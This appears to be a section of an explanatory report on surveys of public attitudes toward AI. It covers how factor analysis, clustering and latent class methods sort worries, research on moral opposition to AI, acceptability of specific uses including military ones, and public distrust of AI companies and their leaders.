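Mixing statements for and against AI in one questionnaire can also create factors. Some people agree with both kinds of statement, a tendency called acquiescence, and this can make the two kinds look like separate attitudes. *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* reports that a single factor fit the answers badly, scoring 0.63 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit, while separate factors for positive and negative statements scored 0.85. A Chinese version of another questionnaire,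 described in *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, was meant to cover people's thoughts, feelings and behavior toward AI. Those three parts correlated at more than 0.98, so they were practically the same thing, but the positive and negative statements again formed separate factors.

Acquiescence is only one possible reason people report both enthusiasm and worry about AI. Many sincerely hold both attitudes, like the 15% of adults who told Pew that AI's risks and benefits were both high. Whatever the reason, a low score on one attitude is a poor guide to the other.

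Careless or unstable answers, by contrast, make correlations too small. If someone's answer about job loss depends partly on what they read that morning, that part of the answer can't correlate with anything. The Annenberg Public Policy Center measured this instability by interviewing 1,241 people twice in 2026, about four months apart. Their answers about AI's expected impact on the country correlated at 0.64 between the two interviews, and their answers about local data centers at 0.55.

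The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two questions' stabilities multiplied together. If the Clearer Thinking questions were as stable as Annenberg's question about AI's impact, the correlation between the underlying worries would be

$$\frac{0.48}{\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.64}} = 0.75$$

This correction is only an illustration, because Clearer Thinking didn't interview its participants twice and some of Annenberg's respondents must have actually changed their minds in four months. If the stability were 0.80, the corrected figure would be 0.60.

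It is possible to allow for both problems together. Suppose that a share $s$ of the variation in every answer comes from a person's lasting habits in using the scale. Those habits add $s$ to the correlation between two worries, and they also add $s$ to the stability of each answer, because the person brings them to the next survey. The correlation between the worries themselves is then

$$\frac{0.48 - s}{0.64 - s}$$

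The estimate is 0.75 if answering habits play no part, 0.67 if they account for 15% of the variation, and 0.53 if they account for 30%. Nobody has measured this share, $s$, for these questions, but even a large value leaves a substantial link between worries. The general concern factor, the underlying level of worry that Travis M. inferred, is therefore probably not just an artifact of the answer scale.

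### Why some researchers find nine factors, or twelve

Two other studies analyzed AI attitudes in the same way and found many more factors. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (Uğur and Dursun, 2025) found nine in a survey of 1,151 adults, and *The Nature of Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Among Mass Publics* (Urbina and Smirnov, 2024), a conference presentation, found 12. The University of South Carolina's tracker of opinion on AI (USC, 2025) found two. The counts differ mostly because the surveys asked different questions.

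| Study | What the questions covered | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| Travis M. | Concern about 16 harms, one question each | 1 dominant |
| Uğur and Dursun | 63 statements about anxiety, job loss, surveillance, robots turning on people, confidence with technology and willingness to learn | 9 |
| Urbina and Smirnov | More than 50 questions, mainly on social media algorithms, facial recognition and driverless cars | 12 |
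| USC | Confidence in 15 institutions and platforms, including AI tools | 2 |

A topic can only produce a factor of its own if the survey asks several questions about it. Imagine a public in which two questions about the same AI topic correlate at 0.6 and two questions about different topics at 0.3. One pollster asks a single question on each of 12 topics. The first eigenvalue is $1 + 11 \times 0.3 = 4.3$ and the other 11 are 0.7 each, so the Kaiser criterion keeps one factor. Another pollster asks the same public four questions on each topic, 48 in all. The first eigenvalue is now 16, and the next 11 are

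$$1 + 3 \times 0.6 - 4 \times 0.3 = 1.6$$

The same rule now keeps 12 factors. The first pollster could report that opinion about AI has one dimension and the second that it has 12, even though people's opinions are the same in both surveys.

Urbina and Smirnov's result looks much like that of this second survey. They used answers from more than 5,000 adults to a Pew survey of November 2021, which asked many questions about each of a few technologies. Facial recognition alone produced four factors, for public surveillance, bias, policing and commercial uses, so people who accept it in one setting may reject it in another. A survey with one question on facial recognition couldn't have detected how finely people's views divide within the topic.

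Uğur and Dursun, of Sakarya University in Turkey, took groups of statements from existing questionnaires. Each group covered one subject, such as losing one's job to AI or confidence with technology, and the nine factors they found largely match those groups. Two of the nine, confidence in using technology and willingness to learn about AI, aren't objections. The other seven are mostly varieties of fear, so this study doesn't cover all four objections either. Readers should also treat the paper's reporting with some caution, because one of its preliminary tests has 190 degrees of freedom, which is right for 20 questions, while 63 questions would need 1,953.

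The nine factors were also related to one another, mostly with correlations between 0.15 and 0.61. Fear that AI might act against human control correlated at 0.42 with anxiety about losing jobs to it. Several distinct fears can therefore exist alongside a general tendency to be fearful, just as people who are good at algebra tend to be good at geometry, though these are different skills. Oddly, one of the largest correlations (0.61) was between general anxiety about AI and willingness to learn about it. Perhaps people who follow AI closely become both curious and anxious. The correlation could also arise if many respondents agreed with most of the statements, which all used a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

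In July 2025, the South Carolina researchers had 1,009 people rate their confidence in 15 institutions, including universities, the press, the political parties, business, TikTok and "AI tools". Confidence in universities, the news media and the Democratic Party formed one group, while confidence in AI tools fell into the other, with business, major corporations, the government and social media platforms. People seem to trust or distrust AI much as they trust or distrust big business. That supports the idea that some distrust of AI is really distrust of companies, as it is for Walt. But the analysis didn't cover worries about harm, so it can't show whether distrustful people are also the frightened ones.

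Two factors with similar names can also contain different objections. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, measured "techno-skepticism" among 3,524 American adults with four questions. Palm and colleagues quote two of them, one about discomfort with new technologies and one about new technologies being more about profits than about improving lives. Ruth might agree with the first and Walt with the second, but the score adds the two together. The study also found that people who expected to benefit from AI were more willing to see it used, but expecting a benefit had no such effect on their support for governing it. This suggests that opinion about AI does not run along a single line from for to against, because expecting a benefit should then also have reduced support for governing it.

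None of these studies asked the same people about all four objections. The next section covers separate evidence that a single factor underlies moral objections to many different uses of AI.

### Sorting people instead of questions

Factor analysis groups questions, while other methods group people into segments with similar patterns of answers. These other methods look better suited to finding out whether Ruth, Walt, Denise and Owen are four kinds of voter or one. If the objections belonged to separate camps, one segment should score high on fear of catastrophe and low on belief that AI is useless, another should show the reverse, and so on. If one general attitude lay behind all the objections, the segments would differ only in how strongly they objected overall, with the same group highest on every question.

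One method, k-means clustering, treats each person's scores as a point on a map. The researcher picks a number of segments, say three, and the software places three centers on the map. It assigns every person to the nearest center, moves each center to the middle of its people, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It always produces as many groups as the researcher requests, even if people are spread evenly across the map.

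*It's not the AI, it's us* (He, 2025) used k-means to group respondents to the same Pew survey that Urbina and Smirnov used. It clustered them on two scores. One averaged six questions about how people would feel about AI doing various kinds of work, and the other averaged six about techniques for enhancing human abilities. This produced 2,951 "Skeptics", 4,336 "Cautious" people and 2,639 "Optimists". On ten further questions, about topics ranging from science in general to brain implants, the Skeptics were always the most negative and the Optimists the least.

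He reads this as evidence of three distinct and stable groups. The same result would appear if attitudes varied continuously across the population and the software divided them into three. Averaging six questions into one score had already removed any difference between someone who dislikes one use of AI and someone who dislikes another. So researchers who kept every question separate found 12 factors in the same survey, while he reduced 12 of its questions to two scores and found three ordered groups.

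The groups also differed much more on some questions than on others. He's test statistics imply that a person's group accounts for about 29% of the variation in whether people are more excited or concerned about AI, about 19% for opinions about driverless cars, and less than 2% for facial recognition. A person's general attitude therefore barely predicted their view of facial recognition, the topic on which Urbina and Smirnov found four separate factors.

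Latent class analysis is a more elaborate method. The researcher assumes that the population contains a certain number of hidden segments, and that each segment has its own probability of giving each answer to each question. Within a segment, one answer reveals nothing about the next. The probability of any full set of answers is then

$$P(\text{answers}) = \sum_{k} \pi_k \prod_{j} P(\text{answer to question } j \mid \text{segment } k)$$

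where $\pi_k$ is the size of segment $k$. The software searches for the sizes and probabilities that make the actual answers most likely. It can place people in segments only with some probability, which is an advantage over k-means, since most people don't fit one type perfectly.

Rafe and colleagues used this method on their nine Pew questions and settled on four segments. The "AI Ambivalent" (10.6% of adults) spread their answers widely and often said they were not concerned. On all six concerns, "Moderate Skeptics" (17.5%) mostly answered "somewhat concerned", "Concerned Pragmatists" (42.8%) mostly "very concerned", and people in "Extreme Alarm" (29.1%) mostly "extremely concerned". Rafe and colleagues argue that these are qualitatively different groups rather than points on a single continuum. On the six concerns, though, the segments are ordered by level of concern, and each corresponds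 to an answer option.

The researchers' choice of four segments was partly a judgment call. The statistical measure of fit kept improving up to seven segments, the most they tried. They chose four because the improvement slowed there and a fifth segment would have contained only 1.5% of people. The four segments didn't fully account for the answers, which were still related within segments for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. These remaining links grouped the questions by answer format, with the six concern questions in one block and the other three in another.

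One result broke the pattern. When the survey asked whether AI or humans would drive better, Moderate Skeptics rated AI lowest, below even the Extreme Alarm segment. Rafe and colleagues explain this by saying that the question depends on trust in AI rather than concern. Their own figures don't support that, because 79% of the Extreme Alarm segment and 68% of Concerned Pragmatists distrusted AI to make important decisions, compared with 46% of Moderate Skeptics. The driving question may instead reflect beliefs about competence, since it is the only one in the analysis that asks whether AI does something well. The most alarmed people weren't the most doubtful, and some may fear AI because they think it works. This is weak evidence, though, because the highest and lowest segments differed by only about a third of a point on a four-point scale.

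Researchers can also form segments without using opinions about AI, then check whether the segments disagree about it. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) grouped 40,960 people in 24 countries by their broader values and social position. The 11 resulting segments ranged only from 49% to 62% favorable toward AI, and most of the disagreement was between people in the same segment. Optimism about science and technology in general was the best predictor of a favorable view. In this international sample, at least, AI hasn't yet become an issue that divides people along familiar political or cultural lines. A later section on coalitions describes the named segments into which American pollsters have divided voters.

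### Opinions that change separately

Each study so far measured opinion at one moment. If a single attitude lay behind every objection, we might also expect them to rise and fall together over time. Annenberg's two 2026 surveys let us check this, since most of the same people took part in both.

| Share of American adults | February–March | June–July | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are against building data centers nearby | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |
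| Say that government regulation of AI falls short | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Expect AI's impact on the country to be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |

Opposition to data centers rose by 12 points in four months, while support for more regulation and pessimism about AI changed so little that the differences could be chance. Among the 1,241 people who answered both surveys, opposition to data centers rose by 12.5 points and pessimism fell by 1.4 points, so the rise in opposition didn't come from different people answering the second survey.

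Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) also reports that opinions of AI differ more by how much people use it than opinions of local data centers do. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Opposition to local data centers was 64% among non-users and 60% among heavy users, and it had risen by 11 or 12 points among non-users, light users and heavy users.

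This doesn't disprove the general concern factor, because average opposition can change over time without changing how people's opinions correlate. Suppose everyone in a county became one step more opposed to data centers after a noisy one opened. The average would rise, but the people who had been most opposed would still be the most opposed, so the correlation between that opposition and pessimism about AI would stay the same. The Annenberg surveys do show that local protests, electricity bills, a planning dispute or other specific causes can change people's view on a particular objection without changing their broader view of AI.

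A single summary question can miss a large change in public opinion. According to Change Research (2026), the share of voters opposed to building data centers across the United States rose from 14% in March 2025 to 42% in December and 53% in April 2026. Between June 2025 and June 2026, the share of adults who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI went from 50% to 52%.

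## Moral opposition

Surveys that list AI's harms can miss people with moral objections, such as an organist who regards machine-written hymns as forgeries. To find them, researchers ask opponents of AI what would change their minds.

### Wrong in itself, or wrong because of its effects

Researchers usually identify moral opposition by testing for consequence insensitivity. They ask opponents whether they would still object to AI if its risks were small and its benefits large.

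Psychologists who study moral conviction also look for two related signs. Quantity insensitivity means that the amount makes no difference, so one forged hymn is as wrong as a thousand. Universalism means that the act is wrong everywhere, even in a country where everybody approves of it. Most people feel this way about slavery, but few do about speed limits. Most would accept a higher limit if cars became safer, mind a hundred speeding drivers more than one, and let other countries set their own limits.

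A question meant to identify moral opposition may set aside AI's benefits but not its harms. Suppose a pollster asks whether creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits. Ruth, who thinks creating AI is wrong in itself, says yes. Owen, who fears that AI will kill everyone, can also say yes, because no benefit would make up for that. Only a question that asks them to assume AI is both safe and beneficial would distinguish their views.

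### Unease and refusal

The University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of October 2025 asked only about benefits. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports how 2,519 American adults rated five moral statements about creating or using AI and, separately, a list of predictions about what AI in science and technology would do. The table gives all five moral statements and one of the predictions.

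| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will cross boundaries that should never be crossed (prediction) | 59.4% | 21.7% | 18.9% |
| It would be irresponsible not to create AI, given the potential benefits | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.8% |
| Humanity should not have the power to create AI | 28.9% | 24.9% | 46.2% |
| Humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of AI | 26.7% | 29.6% | 43.8% |
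| It is wrong to create AI, regardless of the potential benefits | 26.5% | 24.0% | 49.5% |
| Creating AI is a matter of right and wrong | 24.2% | 36.8% | 39.0% |

More than twice as many people expect AI to cross forbidden boundaries as think it is wrong to create AI. At least a third of adults expect AI to cross those boundaries but don't say creating it is wrong, and at least 9% expect this and disagree that creating AI is wrong. Since 61.2% of the sample supported research involving AI, at least a fifth of adults must support the research while expecting AI to cross those boundaries.

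These answers are compatible. People can expect AI to cross a boundary without thinking it wrong to create AI, just as they can expect drunk driving without thinking it wrong to build cars. A law protecting the boundary might address the first concern, but a law that lets companies keep building AI would not satisfy someone who thinks creating it is wrong. The 59% figure measures unease, and most of the uneasy do not reject AI outright.

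Even the 26.5% is a rough measure of refusal. About half of that group only "somewhat" agreed, and 7.1% of adults agreed strongly. Some will have answered as Owen would. Others may have meant "unwise" when they agreed with "wrong", because slightly fewer people thought that creating AI was a matter of right and wrong than agreed that it was wrong. The statement could also miss people who think like Ruth, who might not object to the movie recommendations and photo apps that the survey included in its description of AI.

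As many people said that humanity had a moral obligation to take advantage of AI as said that creating it was wrong. Opinion was similarly divided in Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral* (2025), which reports a survey of 1,000 adults who placed AI on a seven-point scale from "extremely immoral" to "extremely moral". About 36% chose the immoral side, 25% the moral side and 39% the exact middle. Half of those on the immoral side were only one step from the middle.

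### The moralization study

The most direct test of whether opposition to AI depends on its consequences is in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, University of Toronto psychologist Michael Inzlicht, and colleagues. The latest version has four studies, up from two in the original.

In the first study, the researchers measured moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI were about as moralized as headlines about vaccines and genetically modified food, where psychologists have studied moral opposition for much longer. Another version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* adds that moral language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. Headlines are evidence about editors more than about the public. Moral language in a headline also doesn't necessarily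 show opposition, since a headline can report a moral argument without taking a side, and moral words can praise a technology as well as condemn it.

The next three surveys asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Only a minority opposed each use, from 6% to 44%, but most of those opponents showed all the signs of moral conviction described above. They said that their view would hold whatever the consequences, that the amount didn't matter, and that the use was wrong everywhere.

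These figures put limits on the share of the public that opposes a given use on moral grounds. If more than half of the opponents of every use were consequence insensitive, they would make up between 3% and 6% of the public for the least opposed use and between 22% and 44% for the most opposed. The proportion of opponents who were consequence insensitive also varied by use. An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most opponents of AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded the risks and benefits, but this was not true of chatbot opponents.

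The researchers then tested whether people had separate moral attitudes to different uses of AI. They used structural equation modeling, which is similar to factor analysis except that researchers specify the factors in advance and check how well each arrangement reproduces the answers. A model with a single factor fit best, meaning that someone who moralizes AI art tends to moralize legal AI too. The researchers take this as evidence of a general moral sentiment about AI.

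When moral opposition to different uses of AI fits a single factor, that factor measures how much a person tends to object compared with others. Most people who score fairly high on it still accept some uses. For example, if 44% of a sample oppose one use and 6% oppose another, at least 38 of every 44 people who oppose the first don't oppose the second.

The fourth study measured behavior by giving participants from two of the earlier surveys, 75 and 573 days later, a grading task in which using AI would have been to their advantage. A moralization score one standard deviation higher was associated with 42% less use of AI. One standard deviation is roughly the distance between an average person and someone who moralizes AI more than five people in six.

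This is the paper's best evidence, because participants had to give up a useful tool rather than just tick a box. The long delay also makes it unlikely that they were just trying to be consistent with their survey answers. But the result doesn't establish that moral conviction caused the refusal. Denise, who thinks AI doesn't work, would also avoid it in a grading task, and if people who doubt AI's competence also tend to moralize it, their doubts could account for part of the 42%. People who had hardly used AI before the first survey may have moralized it partly for that reason, and then continued to avoid it.

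### Are the practical reasons an afterthought?

When moral opponents in these studies explained themselves, they usually gave practical reasons, which may have come after the moral judgment. A 2025 version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* takes the single factor as support for the idea that moral intuition comes first and guides later reasoning. The latest version concludes more modestly that resistance to AI is "partly moral in nature". Inzlicht has been blunter in public. Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), the announcement of a talk he gave that June, describes "a meaningful slice" of the opposition as "a conviction that using AI is wrong, full stop", and argues that moralization leads people to ignore evidence.

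In an everyday version of the argument, a colleague refuses to use AI because of the water it consumes. When you show her the amount is small, she says AI makes things up. When you show her it has become more accurate, she says the struggle of doing the work is the point. If she keeps her view after each reason is answered, those reasons can't have been the basis for it.

That inference is too quick. Someone may reject a house because it is damp, overpriced and next to a highway. Fixing the damp won't make them buy it, but the damp was still a real reason. The colleague's final reason may also have been her main one. She might have started with water because people expect practical objections and tend to argue with them politely, but roll their eyes at talk of craft.

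The survey question avoids some of this difficulty by removing all the bad consequences at once, but it works only if respondents accept the premise. Walt, who distrusts the companies, would ask who had declared AI safe. Even when told to imagine that it was harmless, he might keep answering about the AI he expects Silicon Valley to sell him. Suppose that 60 of 100 opponents say they would still object, but 20 of those 60 have rejected the premise without saying so. Then only 40 would be insensitive to consequences, which is a minority of opponents rather than most of them. A researcher could check for this by asking respondents afterwards how believable the scenario was, or by asking them about a technology that hardly anyone opposes on moral grounds.

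A second objection concerns how the data are interpreted, not whether they are accurate. Moral philosophers call a view deontological when it rests on duties, rights or the nature of an act instead of on results. Ruth thinks that a hymn is something one person offers on behalf of others, and that a machine can't offer anything. She has an argument, good or bad, and its conclusion doesn't depend on what happens to the congregation. A person who opposes torture even when it works is also consequence insensitive, and may have thought about it for years. The survey shows that such people's opposition doesn't depend on consequences, but not whether they reached it by reflection or by instinct.

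Oldemburgo de Mello has taken up this second objection. Her first essay for general readers, *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), appeared in June on Inzlicht's newsletter, with an introduction in which he called AI "normal technology". Her follow-up, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), appeared in August. According to Inzlicht's introduction, she agrees that a deontological objection to AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given what is known about AI and how moralization works. He also stresses that the moralizers are a minority, however loud.

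The researchers grant that a principled objection could be reasonable, so an opponent's insensitivity to consequences doesn't by itself show that they have stopped thinking. Surveys can't settle whether Ruth is right, because that depends on arguments about hymns and about AI.

Another study got nearly the opposite result by asking people what would change their minds. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, showed 197 people descriptions of possible AI systems, such as an AI lawyer or an AI that plans meals. Participants said whether each should be developed, gave a reason, and then completed a sentence about when they would decide the other way. Almost nobody wrote that nothing would change their mind. The most common conditions concerned how well the system worked (53%), followed by its effects on society (42%) and how people used it (32%).

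| | Moralization study | Mun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What opponents had to do | Say whether their view would hold if AI proved beneficial | Name a condition that would reverse their view |
| Result | Most said it would hold | Almost everyone named a condition |
| Likely bias of the format | Invites firmness, since yielding can look weak | Invites flexibility, since the sentence presupposes a condition |

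Some of the conditions people named weren't real concessions. One participant would accept an AI that screened applications for government benefits as long as it didn't make the decisions, which amounts to accepting a different system. Mun and colleagues also pooled opponents' answers with those of supporters, who were naming what would turn them against an AI. Still, because the studies' formats differ so much, the share of opponents whom nothing would persuade could be well below what the moralization study suggests. Nobody seems to have asked the same people both questions.

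### Judgments that depend on the use

If a single moral sentiment lies behind opposition to AI, it may seem strange that opposition ranges from 6% to 44%. The two findings describe different things, as a simple equation shows. Let $y_{ij}$ be person $i$'s judgment of use $j$:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + p_i + u_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $p_i$ is how much more accepting than average the person is, $u_j$ is how much more acceptable than average the use is, and $e_{ij}$ is the remainder. The moralization study's single factor concerns $p_i$. Similarly, some students do better than others on every exam, and some exams are harder for every student.

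*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of the differences between uses. It covered 100 uses and had 589 Americans rate a dozen each, so about 70 people judged each use. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, ranged from 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant to 1.31 for letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Differences between uses ($u_j$) accounted for 36.7% of the variation in individual judgments. The rest came from differences between people, their particular reactions to particular uses, and noise.

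Before rating how acceptable each use was, participants ticked which of five descriptions applied to it, namely risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. Eriksson and colleagues then tested whether these answers could predict the ratings. They set one use aside, fitted an equation to the other 99, predicted the missing rating, and repeated this for all 100. The predictions captured 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability, compared with 69.6% when the equation used only risk and benefit.

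So perceived consequences do most of the work, but not all of it. Dishonesty and unnaturalness come closer to Ruth's objection than to Owen's. For uses by organizations, such as employers, hospitals and governments, the fitted equation was

$$\text{acceptability} = 5.92 - 1.64R + 1.05B - 2.27D - 2.62U - 0.99A$$

where each letter is the share of people, from 0 to 1, who ticked risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness or reduced accountability. Take two uses that differ only in that 60% of people find one unnatural and 10% the other. The equation puts the unnatural one 1.3 points lower. A use that 80% of people think risky would gain the same 1.3 points if nobody thought it risky any more. On these figures, a complete demonstration of safety would roughly cancel out a widespread feeling that something is unnatural. The equation compares uses with one another, though, and doesn't show that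 reassuring people about one use would have this effect.

The 91.4% also overstates how well the model predicts verdicts. Averaging over dozens of people removes most of the disagreement, and the same people ticked the qualities and then gave the verdicts, so some may have rationalized by choosing qualities to match a verdict they had already reached. Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by measuring the qualities separately among people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, then giving the two groups equal weight. The qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variation, about half the original figure.

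In the same check, supporters and opponents largely agreed about which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69), and they agreed fairly well about which were dishonest (0.59) and unnatural (0.55). They hardly agreed about which were beneficial (0.20). People who reject a use on other grounds may then stop seeing its benefits, or people may reject a use because they see no benefit in it. Both explanations fit equally well, and a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish them. The agreement about risk suggests that opponents don't generally invent risks that supporters can't see.

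People with more experience of AI also found its uses more acceptable overall, with a correlation of 0.22, and people who had used a particular application tended to accept that one more. Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether using AI softens objections or whether objectors avoid it, and the same uncertainty applies to the grading task.

People's reasons also vary with the application. Mun and colleagues used an AI model, whose classifications they had checked against human ones, to sort participants' explanations into cost-benefit reasons, about what would result, and rule-based reasons, about what is right in itself, such as "Human interaction is better." Rule-based reasons appeared in 30% of the answers about an AI elementary school teacher and 22% of those about an AI lawyer. Participants were also least likely to want these two systems developed, with 38% in favor of the teacher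 and 52% in favor of the lawyer. For an AI that provides IT support, which 83% wanted developed, 91% of the answers contained cost-benefit reasons.

The same person can evidently judge AI by its costs and benefits when it helps with a broken printer and by a rule when it teaches a class. The study can't show whether people reject AI teachers because of a rule or appeal to the rule after rejecting them, and its 197 participants came from a paid online panel. Still, many people think a relationship with a human teacher is part of what a child should get from school. An objection that appears when a human relationship is at stake and fades when it isn't looks more like a view about teaching than a general reaction to AI.

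Military AI is a harder test, because we might expect moral rules to be strongest about killing. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from analyzing satellite images to a defense system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated three statements of principle, including one that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

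For the six uses combined, people's agreement with those principles had almost no connection with their support for military AI (a standardized coefficient of −0.02, where 0 means none). The belief that AI benefits society had by far the strongest connection, at 0.63. When Jungherr and colleagues looked only at the fully autonomous weapon, agreement with the principles had a stronger negative connection with support, at −0.17. That weapon was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom.

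People who object on principle to machines that kill on their own apparently don't extend the objection to machines that read satellite photographs. This doesn't rule out a general moral sentiment about AI, because Jungherr and colleagues asked about lethal autonomy and never about whether AI itself is wrong. Beliefs about AI's benefits play a large role, which suggests that people do carry a general attitude from one use to the next, as the moralization study found. But that attitude concerns what AI is good for, and the objection on principle appears mainly where a machine kills a person.

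People who saw AI as more dangerous to society were slightly more supportive of its military uses, the reverse of what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted. The researchers suggest that some respondents want their own country to have a powerful technology because they expect its rivals to get it. People can therefore fear AI without wanting to forbid it, even in weapons.

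## Distrust of AI companies

Ruth would object to a machine-written hymn no matter who owned the machine, while Walt objects to the owners. Pollsters usually try to identify people like Walt by asking about trust, but that word can mean at least four things.

### Four things to trust

Someone who trusts the product expects a chatbot's answers to be right. Someone who trusts executives' motives expects them to put the public's interest ahead of profit. Someone who trusts a company's competence believes it can prevent harm if it tries, and someone who trusts regulators expects them to supervise the companies properly.

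A person can have some of these kinds of distrust without the others. Denise, Walt and Owen might all say they don't trust AI, but for different reasons. Denise distrusts the answers. Walt thinks the companies could make AI safe but won't pay for it. Owen may think that some executives sincerely fear a catastrophe but that none of them knows how to prevent one.

Some pollsters ask only whether people trust AI. YouGov (2026) found in February 2026 that 58% of Americans had little or no trust in AI, while a YouGov survey in December 2025 found that 41% distrusted it. The December survey also asked about AI in particular industries, and trust was lowest in finance (19%) and healthcare (23%). Someone who distrusts AI in finance might be worried about the software or the bank.

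Other pollsters specify who or what their trust questions are about. The table combines results from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and Anthropic's survey.

| What people could trust | Poll | Share who trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Information from AI, most or almost all of the time | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 21% |
| Leaders of AI companies, a lot or some | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 24% |
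| Businesses to use AI responsibly, a lot or some | Gallup, 2026 | 27% |
| AI companies to make decisions about AI | Anthropic, late 2025 | 15% |
| State and local government to make those decisions | Anthropic, late 2025 | 19% |
| The federal government to make them | Anthropic, late 2025 | 20% |
| International bodies to make them | Anthropic, late 2025 | 20% |
| Independent experts to make them | Anthropic, late 2025 | 43% |

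The 15% comes from an interested party, since Anthropic is one of the companies in question. The result is unflattering, but it isn't against Anthropic's interests, because the company has proposed mandatory independent testing of the most advanced models, and a public that trusts experts far more than companies would presumably like that idea. In *California AI Compass*, a survey with different sponsors, a similar 18% of Californians said we should trust companies to innovate responsibly without government interference, while 70% wanted strong laws.

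Trust in businesses' use of AI is falling fastest among adults under 30. Gallup found that the share of them with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20% between 2025 and 2026, while the share with none at all rose from 29% to 41%. Republicans trust businesses most, but their share with at least some trust also fell, from 41% to 35%.

None of the polls in the table separates motives from competence. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) covers only motives. In its May 2026 survey, 2,064 adults judged possible reasons why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Big majorities thought the companies wanted more power for themselves and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine and to make everyday tasks easier, so some people must have seen both selfish and helpful motives.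 In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), people also most readily credited AI companies with practical things, namely access to information and scientific research.

### Who people expect to gain

Walt's suspicion is partly about money. *California AI Compass* asked who would benefit most from AI, and 59% named the wealthiest households and corporations, 20% named working and middle-class people, and 20% weren't sure. The wealthiest were the choice of 55% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats. In focus groups, people named Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, and some thought men like them were using AI to get around democracy as well as to get richer.

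People can expect the rich to gain most from AI without distrusting them, since they may think it will make everyone better off and its owners much better off, and be content with that. The question also didn't offer an answer for people who expected the gains to be shared. Still, few people who expect to lose out to a company are likely to trust it to look after them.

### AI or big business?

Americans distrust large companies of most kinds, so distrust of AI companies may have little to do with AI. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (2026) found that 20% of adults had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, a record low and down from 32% in 2020. In the full results (Gallup, 2026), the figure was 17% for big business in general, 28% for banks and 67% for small business.

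It is harder to say whether people distrust AI companies more than large technology companies in general. The Quinnipiac University Poll question about AI company leaders and the Gallup question about large technology companies each had four main answers, but the answers were worded differently.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Fourth answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | a lot, 3% | some, 21% | not so much, 29% | none at all, 45% |
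| Large technology companies | a great deal, 9% | quite a lot, 11% | some, 38% | very little, 39% |

In one poll, 24% had at least some trust in AI leaders, while in another, 58% had at least some confidence in large technology companies. Taken literally, these answers suggest that people trust AI leaders much less. But people may also choose an answer by its position on the scale, picking the second-lowest because they feel moderately negative. By position, the two groups are about equally unpopular, since the top two answers drew 24% for AI leaders and 20% for technology companies. Only a poll that asked about both groups in the same words could settle whether people trust AI leaders less.

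Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans with very little or no confidence in large technology companies rose from 32% to 41%. Gallup found no similar increase for any other institution it asked about that year. AI is an obvious possible cause, but the question didn't mention it, and people have other grievances against companies like Meta.

Those older grievances seem to affect how people see a company's AI. Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024) reported that Americans trusted Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI more than Meta, ByteDance and X, which they knew mainly for social media. People also distinguish the companies from what they make. In Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings* (2025), 59% had a positive view of the computer industry, almost the highest of 25 sectors.

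### How well people know the companies

People can distrust AI companies without knowing much about them. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 46% of respondents said they didn't know enough to judge AI's leaders. Without a "don't know" option, many of them would have had to guess or fall back on a general view of rich executives.

*Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a CNBC poll that asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, with 35% trusting him. Euronews (2026), evidently reporting the same poll, says 65% did not trust him. These figures add up to 100%, so the poll seems not to have offered a "don't know" option, although many respondents probably couldn't identify Nadella. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, did worst, with 81% distrusting him.

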